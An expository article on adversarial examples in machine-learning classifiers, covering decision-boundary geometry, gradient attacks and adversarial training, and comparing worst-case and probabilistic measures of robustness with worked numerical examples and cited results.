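# Decision boundaries in high dimensions: why classifiers that are robust on average still have exploitable weak points

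## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the kind of object they show or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs it classifies correctly. A network with excellent clean accuracy can still misclassify an image that looks identical to one it classifies correctly. Such an image is called an adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberately chosen change, or perturbation, that makes the classifier answer wrongly. Yet the same network will often keep its answer under random noise several times larger than that perturbation.

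### Inputs as points, and the surfaces between classes

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the image is a single point in a space of n dimensions, where n is the number of values. Every possible image of that size, including television static, is a point in the same space.

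Given an input x, the network computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and chooses the class with the highest score. Networks commonly convert the scores into probabilities at the end, but this keeps their order and so doesn't change the choice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the subject's geometry by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes a classifier as partitioning the input space into regions with different labels.

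The boundary between classes i and j is the set of points where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x), and no other class scores higher, since a tie for second place doesn't affect the classifier's answer. The classifier's decision boundary is the union of these boundaries over all pairs of classes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary using only the classifier's answers, not its scores. Under this definition, a point lies on the boundary between i and j if an arbitrarily small step from it can switch the answer from one to the other.

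The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Most of the literature measures this distance with one of two norms. The l2 norm of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. For a given norm and radius ε, the perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all points x + δ where the norm of δ is at most ε. An attacker may pick any point in this ball. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square.

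For example, a classifier with two inputs and two classes might use the scores f_A(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and f_B(x) = 5 − x₁ − x₂. Its decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the point (2, 1), class A scores 7 and class B scores 2, so the classifier chooses A with a lead of 5. The lead shrinks fastest along the direction (−3, −4), by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of Euclidean length, so the l2 margin is 5/5 = 1. The shortest step to the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which ends at (1.4, 0.2), where both classes score 3.4. Under the l-infinity norm, an attacker can change both coordinates by the full allowance. The lead then shrinks by up to 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, so the margin is 5/7, or about 0.71. With a radius of 0.8, the point is therefore safe under the l2 norm but not under the l-infinity norm, which allows a move to (1.2, 0.2), where the classifier chooses B. If only x₁ changes, it must fall by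 about 1.67 to reach the boundary, and a step along (4, −3) never reaches it because that direction is parallel to the boundary.

When a linear classifier has more than two classes, each rival class adds one flat boundary, and the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is the perpendicular step to the nearest boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) bases its attack on this linear case, describing the region around the input as a polyhedron whose closest face is that nearest boundary.

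The sum 3 + 4 in the example above gains a term with each added dimension. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear score with n weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts the score, the score shifts by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. With 3,072 coordinates and the example's average weight of 3.5, a change of less than 0.0005 per coordinate erases a lead of 5. This calculation holds the lead fixed as n grows, but in real data the lead may grow too, because the added weights can also contribute to it.

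Radii in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly. A change of 0.01 to every coordinate has l-infinity norm 0.01 for an image of any size, but its Euclidean length is 0.01 × √n, or about 0.55 for the 32 × 32 image and about 3.9 for the larger one.

### From spam filters to photographs

Email spammers were the first to exploit nearby decision boundaries, by misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the scientific study of these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. For some years afterwards, many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF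 files, and their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the files, which they credited to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and his co-workers suspected instead that the attack failed because it was suited mainly to linear classifiers.

Their own attack, also from 2013, followed the slope of the classifier's score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in the online version of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often about a hundred keywords occurred in it. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. With the detector's threshold set to give 0.5% false alarms, five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as it can from the training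 examples). Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was almost flat far from the boundary and the search had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, the networks became much easier to evade. The attacker didn't need the detector itself, since a stand-in model built from 100 files worked almost as well.

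According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and his co-workers discovered adversarial examples in image recognition while trying to see what a deep network had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) sought the perturbation r of least Euclidean length such that the network gives the altered image x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays in its permitted range. They solved this minimisation problem approximately, and succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

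Networks trained on different data partly share their weak directions. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Perturbations just large enough to fool a network trained on one half caused a 5.9% error rate in a similar network trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. A perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary therefore usually doesn't cross another's.

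### Attacks that follow the slope, and training against them

Training a network means adjusting the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. A gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to all n input coordinates. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves each coordinate up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst perturbation in the l-infinity ball. For a curved boundary it is only a first guess, which projected gradient descent improves by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the slope after each and moving the point back to the ball if it has left. Most versions run the search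 from several random starting points in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may only have got stuck, as it did on the flat scores of the PDF detectors.

At each step, adversarial training uses such an attack to generate adversarial examples against the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the aim as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any permitted change δ to the input x can produce, where y is the true label. The attack looks for the largest loss, and the training minimises the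 average. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a faster version with one-step attacks on MNIST, which reduced the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size per pixel left it at 86.2%. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, Mądry and colleagues reached an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated that adversarial training takes up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training.

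### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far "answers wrongly" has passed without comment, but it hides a choice. Write h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which differ in what one compares h(x′) with:

1. Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the classifier's own answer to the original.
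2. Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is false of the perturbed input.
3. Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.

The second definition differs from the other two when the classifier is perfect. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the real classes A and B divide exactly along the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, so that h and c agree everywhere. Moving (2, 1) to (1.2, 0.2) changes the classifier's answer from A to B, and B is correct for the new input. This is still an adversarial example under the first and third definitions. Under the second, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples because no change to an input can make it misclassify, so Diochnos and colleagues assign it zero adversarial risk and infinite robustness.

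An imperfect classifier can seem robust when robustness is measured by how many changes it takes to alter its prediction, even if far fewer changes would make that prediction wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits of the form "positive if all of these bits are 1". If the true rule involves 4 bits and the learned rule requires those 4 and 36 others, changing the learned rule's answer typically requires setting about 20 bits to 1. Making it wrong takes only about 2 flips on average, because once the 4 relevant bits are all 1, the string is truly positive and the learned rule still rejects it. The margin, as defined above, measures the distance to a change in prediction, so a large margin guarantees that the prediction stays the same under small changes but not that it is correct.

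The three definitions are equivalent if the classifier was right about the original, h(x) = c(x), and no permitted perturbation changes the true label, c(x′) = c(x). The second assumption alone makes the error region and corrupted instance definitions equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both assumptions hold approximately in practice, where classifiers are accurate and perturbations small, so the definitions are nearly equivalent. That is reasonable for a photograph with invisible changes, but not when the ball is large enough to turn one thing into another, and a mathematician proving a result about every possible classifier cannot assume it. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error region definition as the default, although it requires knowing the true label of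 x′, and experimenters usually know only that of x.

### The puzzle in one network

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that tolerated random noise fairly well but failed on much smaller perturbations chosen to fool it. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units each and read MNIST digits. It classified all its training images correctly and misclassified 1.54% of the test images. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 was added to every pixel of the training images, it misclassified 4.3% of them. When the chosen perturbations were added instead, with an average size of only 0.065 per pixel, it misclassified all of them. Over 784 pixels, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 8.4 and the chosen perturbation about 1.8. The same pattern appears in larger networks and on other kinds of images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most networks in practical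 use tolerate random noise of very large variance, but that for virtually any input, a very small step in some direction reaches the decision boundary.

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well to test data can be confused by inputs that look just like ordinary ones. They suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test input, much as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point. They said they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur.

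## What average measures of robustness leave out

If adversarial examples are as rare as Szegedy and colleagues suggested but lie close to almost every input, the same network will look robust under one measure and fragile under another. A measure of robustness can take either the average or the worst value over the possible perturbations of each input, and then again over all the inputs. Averaging can hide a single vulnerable direction at one input, or a minority of inputs that are poorly protected.

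### Five measures

As before, h(x) is the classifier's answer to an input x. The true label of x is y, and m(x) is the margin of x. P stands for probability and E for the average over the data.

| Measure | Formula | Perturbations | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | P[h(x) = y] | none | average |
| Probabilistic robustness at x | PR(x) = P[h(x + δ) = y], with δ random | average | a single input |
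| Class stability | E[m(x)] | worst | average |
| Robust accuracy at radius ε | P[h(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] | worst | average |
| Smallest margin | minimum of m(x) | worst | worst |

The formula for probabilistic robustness follows *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training methods. Its value depends on the distribution of the perturbation δ, which the evaluator must choose. If δ is uniform over the perturbation ball, PR(x) is the share of the ball's volume in which the classifier gives the right answer. Averaging PR(x) over the data gives a single figure for the whole classifier, averaged over both perturbations and data points.

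Class stability comes from *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), which uses it in theorems that relate robustness to model size. Margins don't depend on the true label, so class stability means little without clean accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has infinite margins, even if most of its answers are wrong.

The smallest margin has to be defined over a stated set of inputs. Over the whole input space, it is zero for any classifier that gives more than one answer, because points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. It is informative for a finite set, such as the test images, or for data that leave a gap between the classes.

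### The same average from different weaknesses

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of the random perturbations of every input. Its mean probabilistic robustness is 0.99, but its robust accuracy is zero, because every input has some perturbation that it misclassifies. Another classifier correctly classifies every perturbation of 99% of inputs and no perturbation of the remaining 1%. Its mean is also 0.99, but its robust accuracy is 99%.

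Averaging margins over inputs can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose classifiers A and B both classify every clean input correctly. A has a margin of 0.5 on every input, while B has a margin of 1.0 on 90% of inputs and 0.01 on the other 10%. B's class stability is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, compared with 0.5 for A. But at ε = 0.1, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 90%. An attacker who can choose which input to alter needs a perturbation only one-fiftieth as large against B as against A.

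At ε = 0.6 the order is reversed, with B still at 90% and A at zero. For this reason *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robust accuracy at every ε, as a robustness–perturbation curve, instead of at one radius. When all clean answers are correct, the area under this curve equals the class stability, because an input with margin m counts as robust from ε = 0 up to ε = m. A's curve stays at 100% until 0.5 and then drops to zero, so its area is 0.5. B's stays at 100% until 0.01 and then at 90% until 1.0, so its area is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.901. The curve shows the 10% of inputs where B is weak as a drop at 0.01, but the area alone does not.

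Even the full curve of robust accuracy against ε doesn't show which inputs are weak. Take a problem with ten equally common classes and two classifiers, C and D, whose robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 90%. C's vulnerable inputs are spread evenly across the classes, so every class has a robust accuracy of 90%. D's vulnerable inputs make up one entire class, so that class has a robust accuracy of 0% and the other nine have 100%. If the overall distribution of margins is the same for both classifiers, their curves coincide at every ε. The difference would matter to a driver if D's vulnerable class were stop signs.

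### Unequal protection across classes

In real networks, average robustness can hide large gaps between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 11.3% of clean cat images and 1.8% of clean car images. After adversarial training, these error rates rose to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the ordinary network failed on every cat and car image. The adversarially trained network failed on an average of 56.4% of images across all classes, but on 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars.

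Xu and colleagues explained the gap with a model of two classes that form Gaussian clouds on either side of zero, one wider than the other. If an attacker can move each coordinate by ε, the worst attack shifts both centres towards zero by ε in each coordinate. The linear classifier with the fewest errors under attack therefore best separates the shifted clouds, and its boundary lies further into the wide cloud.

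Making a classifier more robust overall can increase its errors on the class it already handles worse. For example, suppose two classes in one dimension have centres at −2 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best boundary for clean inputs is at −0.34, where the classifier gets 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class wrong. If an attacker can move inputs by 1, the best boundary shifts to 0.24. The clean error then falls to 1.3% for the narrow class but rises to 18.9% for the wide class.

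Later work tries to measure and reduce differences in robustness between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes, and proposes a way to quantify the disparity for a given network without attacking or retraining it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adjusts the weight of each class during adversarial training and judges the result by both the average robust accuracy and that of the least robust class. It also reports that the distribution of robust accuracy across classes has two peaks, and leaves the cause to future work. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives an upper bound on the worst class's error under attack and adds a training penalty based on how the network confuses classes with one another.

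Worst-class robust accuracy would distinguish C, at 90%, from D, at zero. But it still averages over the inputs in each class, so a class with a good score can contain inputs with almost no margin.

### Weak individual inputs

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for such inputs by planting them. They relabeled the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that a linear estimate placed nearest a decision boundary, giving each the class that a reference network ranked second. They then trained a network adversarially on the altered data, and it learned the false label for 67.4% of the relabeled images. For each of these, they searched for a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value that would restore the true label.

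Attacks succeeded on 91.1% of the planted images, compared with 36.8% of ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. With perturbations half as large, they still succeeded on 61.1% of the planted images. Robust accuracy on the test set barely differed, at 51.3% with the planted images and 49.4% without them. It also did not predict how vulnerable the planted images would be. Across three kinds of adversarial training, robust accuracy ranged only from 49.8% to 52.7%, while the attack success rate on the planted images ranged from 64.3% to 91.1%.

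Jung and Szyller saw the same unevenness in certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, changes the network's answer. With a method that averages the network's answers over added noise, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones. None of the attacks succeeded within a certified radius, so the certificates held.

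The false labels probably cause part of the weakness. If similar images all carry the true label, a network can assign the false label only in a small region around the planted image, which leaves that image a small margin. A control experiment with another form of adversarial training supports this explanation. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, the attacks still succeeded on 52.3% of the images whose false label the network had learned, compared with 38.8% of ordinary images. The successful perturbations were even smaller on average than those for the deliberately chosen images. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred training images can have very small margins without changing the average, but it doesn't show how many correctly labelled images have such small margins.

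### Measures between the average and the worst case

Measuring robustness on the worst inputs is less controversial than measuring it under the worst perturbation of each input. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the usual attacker, who searches all permitted perturbations exhaustively, as possibly "too strong and unnatural, especially in high-dimension". Networks trained against the worst perturbation also lose accuracy on clean inputs, and critics of worst-case measures argue that this sacrifice guards against events that would almost never happen by chance.

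Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a measure that ranges from average to worst-case loss. They compute (E[L(x + δ)^q])^(1/q), where L is the loss and the expectation is over random perturbations δ. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst perturbation counts. If 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 10 and the rest a loss of 0.1, the measure is about 0.2 at q = 1, 1.0 at q = 2 and 6.3 at q = 10.

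Such a scale needs a very large q to register a very small harmful region. If the share of perturbations with a loss of 10 were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 1%, the measure at q = 10 would be 0.1, as if the region didn't exist, and q would have to reach 100 before the measure rose to 1. Rice and colleagues consider some of this insensitivity an advantage, because they think worst-case robustness gives too much weight to regions of practically zero probability. Their example is Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, so the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the input and is of no use for evaluating the classifier.

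Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that nobody can tell what a particular q means for robustness. They instead set a tolerance ρ and count an input as robust if at most that share of perturbations fools the classifier. Their score is ProbAcc(ρ) = P[PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ], the share of inputs that meet the tolerance. It distinguishes the two classifiers described earlier, which both have a mean of 0.99. At ρ = 0.005, the classifier with a few bad perturbations around every input scores zero, while the one with a few bad inputs scores 99%.

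Robey and colleagues supported their case with a theorem about two Gaussian classes of equal width in d dimensions, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an l2 ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier for tolerance ρ only has to allow for a shift v, the distance from the ball's centre to a flat boundary that cuts off a cap with share ρ of the ball's volume. This distance is ε when there is no tolerance and zero when the tolerance is one half. For any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error compared with the best classifier for clean data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, but for ρ = 0 it does not shrink. They also proved that for some sets of candidate classifiers, learning with a tolerance takes a fixed number of training examples, while learning against the worst case can take arbitrarily many.

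Robey and colleagues take the vanishing loss of accuracy as evidence that worst-case robustness is needlessly conservative. The theorem also shows that a requirement that tolerates some harmful perturbations is weak in high dimensions, since a classifier built only for clean inputs nearly meets it. Their experiments support this. They trained a network to reduce the average loss over the most harmful share ρ of randomly drawn perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it reached a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.6%, compared with 84.8% and 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network. Under a gradient-based attack, however, the adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 50.0%, while theirs fell to 0.7%, slightly below the 1.3% of a network trained in the ordinary way.

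Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise the tolerance ρ as one more number for the evaluator to justify, and note that researchers have never agreed which measure represents robustness. They add that the definition puts no emphasis on a right answer at x itself. It does not penalise a region of errors that fills less than ρ of the ball, even if x lies inside that region. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, identify geometric pathologies in Robey and colleagues' formulation and propose to fix them with penalties based on a generalised perimeter of the decision regions.

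Other successors also aim to resist most perturbations but change how the network is trained. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates adversarial examples and gives the most extreme ones the least weight, so that the network doesn't concentrate on them. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

### Who or what chooses the perturbation

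Defenders of worst-case measures reply that an attacker searches for harmful perturbations rather than drawing them at random. Anyone with access to the weights can use the gradient of the loss to find one, however little of the ball such perturbations occupy. Robey and colleagues' own result under attack illustrates this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measure robustness to noise and to attackers on one scale. They specify a set of possible perturbation distributions and take the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them produces. If the set contains only one distribution, the result is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution within the perturbation ball, including those that always produce one particular perturbation at each input, the result equals robust accuracy. Sets between these extremes give values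 between the two. Wang and colleagues also show that letting the perturbation depend on the input never raises robustness. Camera noise that is the same for every scene is therefore at most as dangerous as noise that varies with the scene, and an attacker who tailors a perturbation to each image is the worst case.

Robust accuracy and average accuracy under random noise can favour different classifiers. Suppose classifier E errs on one trillionth of the ball around every input, while classifier F withstands every perturbation in the ball at 95% of inputs but fails under half of the perturbations at the other 5%. E's robust accuracy is zero and F's is 95%. Under uniform random noise, E makes one error in a trillion and F errs 2.5% of the time. A hospital whose scanner adds that noise, and whose images attackers cannot alter, should choose E. The operator of a spam filter should choose F, since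 spammers will look for a perturbation that works.

The quality of the hospital's choice depends on how well it describes the noise. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that worst-case attacks may represent medical practice poorly. They tested networks on images of nine classes of bowel tissue under corruptions such as blur and changes in brightness. One network had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. An average-case test can therefore be severe when it includes the disturbances that occur in use, which a test with only uniform pixel noise would have left out.

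Whether users must choose between adversarial and probabilistic robustness in practice depends partly on which inputs are counted. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually improves both, and usually gives higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed for random noise. They calculate probabilistic robustness only over inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the others. They argue that a network isn't meaningfully robust if it merely keeps giving the same wrong answer. But Robey and colleagues' formula counts such an input as a failure. Zhang and colleagues' measure shows how well correct answers survive noise, while Robey and colleagues' formula measures how many answers are correct under noise.

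The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. The table below uses *PRBench* results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. The "all inputs" columns multiply the rate for initially correct inputs by the clean accuracy, so they count initially wrong inputs as wrong under noise too. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

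| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise 0.03, initially correct inputs | Noise 0.03, all inputs | Noise 0.12, initially correct inputs | Noise 0.12, all inputs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Under the weaker noise, the adversarially trained network keeps the largest share of its correct answers, but its accuracy is still about ten percentage points lower because it started lower. The critics' complaint about lost accuracy is therefore justified for a user who faces only noise of that size. When the noise is four times as strong, the adversarially trained network both keeps the largest share of its correct answers and has the highest accuracy. The other two networks offer no protection against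 an attacker.

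## Why random noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

In the small network that Szegedy and colleagues tested in 2013, noise of Euclidean length 8.4 changed few answers, while chosen perturbations of length 1.8 changed them all. The noise had less effect because its length was spread over all 784 dimensions, and only movement towards the boundary can cross it. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the noise moves an image by only about 0.3 along any one direction. An attacker can apply the whole 1.8 in the direction of the boundary.

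### The calculation for a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies a distance ε away. Let w be the unit vector pointing from the input straight at the boundary. A perturbation v moves the input across the boundary if its component along w, the sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, is greater than ε. The rest of v moves the input parallel to the boundary.

Now let v be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Its squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ², so for large n its length is almost always close to σ√n. Its component along w is a sum of independent normal variables with a total variance of σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Since w has length 1, the bracket equals 1, and the component has standard deviation σ however large n is. If the noise is δ times as long as the margin (δ is a plain number here, not a perturbation), then σ√n = δε, so σ = δε/√n. The probability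 that the component exceeds ε is

P(crossing) = Φ(−ε/σ) = Φ(−√n/δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

In three dimensions, noise five times as long as the margin crosses the boundary 36% of the time. A 32 × 32 colour image has n = 3,072 dimensions, so √n is about 55. The same noise then typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by 9% of the margin, and it crosses with a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁸. Noise ten times as long as the margin crosses about once in 67 million draws. To cross in 1% of draws, the noise must be about 24 times as long as the margin.

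Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a matching bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δε. The probability of crossing is at most ½(1 − 1/δ²)^(n/2), which for n = 3,072 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at δ = 5 and 10⁻⁷ at δ = 10. The bound assumes that the boundary is flat near the input, but makes no assumptions about the data or training. For any fixed δ it shrinks exponentially with n, so finding the boundary by random sampling takes exponentially many draws. This no longer holds if the noise has a fixed size per pixel, because its length then grows as √n. The probability of crossing is then Φ(−ε/σ), which depends only on the ratio of the margin ε to the noise σ in a single pixel.

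Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) express the same gap as a distance in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measure how far an input must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the classifier's answer changes. A step in a random direction typically moves the input towards a flat boundary by only 1/√n of the step's length, so the distance is around √n times the margin. That is a factor of 55 for the small colour image and nearly 400 for one of 224 × 224 pixels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise describe how the boundary of a typical network appears far away in a two-dimensional slice through an image along random directions.

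Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search freely, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. A step in the best direction within that subspace covers √(m/n) of its length towards the boundary, so the attacker needs a perturbation √(n/m) times the margin. If m is 1% of n, that is only ten times the margin. In one demonstration, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which left about one of every 228 input dimensions. They could still change a network's answer with a perturbation too faint to see.

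Fawzi and colleagues' theorem extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least 15,000 times the margin, a severe condition. The required radius is inversely proportional to m, the dimension of the random subspace containing the perturbation, and their experiments mostly used larger values of m, where the condition is easier to meet. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes), they compared the measured distances with the predicted √(n/m) times the margin, where n is the number of input dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of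 its dimensions. These ratios support the prediction for partly random perturbations but don't test the full √n gap for a single random direction.

### What noise does to real networks

Sutton and colleagues tested noise on four sets of images: CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and ImageNet. For the first three, they trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images. Their attack computed the slope of the loss once for each correctly classified image, then tried 256 evenly spaced step lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction. They used the shortest step that changed the classification as ε. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball and scaled them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times ε.

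The table gives their results for test images. For the first three sets, the figures are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes. The noise columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the predicted class.

| Images | Numbers per image | Clean accuracy | Open to attack | Noise 2ε | Noise 5ε | Noise 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
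| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

The main pattern agrees with the theory. Noise five times as long as a successful attack left almost all CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, and ImageNet images, with 49 times as many input values, withstood noise ten times as long. But results varied widely around the medians. At ten times ε, noise flipped 4.7% of attackable images when the classes were deer and horse, and 58.8% when they were dog and truck.

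Yet the rates are far higher than a flat boundary at distance ε would produce. With 2,000 draws at ten times ε, a CIFAR-10 image should have a 0.003% chance of flipping at least once under the formula, but 41% of images did. For ImageNet, the predicted chance per draw is about 10⁻³²⁹. The comparison is less clear for Fashion MNIST, because Sutton and colleagues fed the network three copies of each grey image. If all three copies had the same noise, there were 784 independent noise values, and nearly every image should flip at least once at ten times ε. If each copy had separate noise, the predicted share is about 0.1%.

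Counting an image as flipped if any of 2,000 draws changes its classification makes the noise look more effective than it is. In two of the examples that Sutton and colleagues printed, noise at ten times ε flipped a cat image in 83 of the 2,000 draws (4.15%) and an aeroplane image in 4 (0.2%). But even 0.2% is more than 100,000 times the rate for a flat boundary at distance ε.

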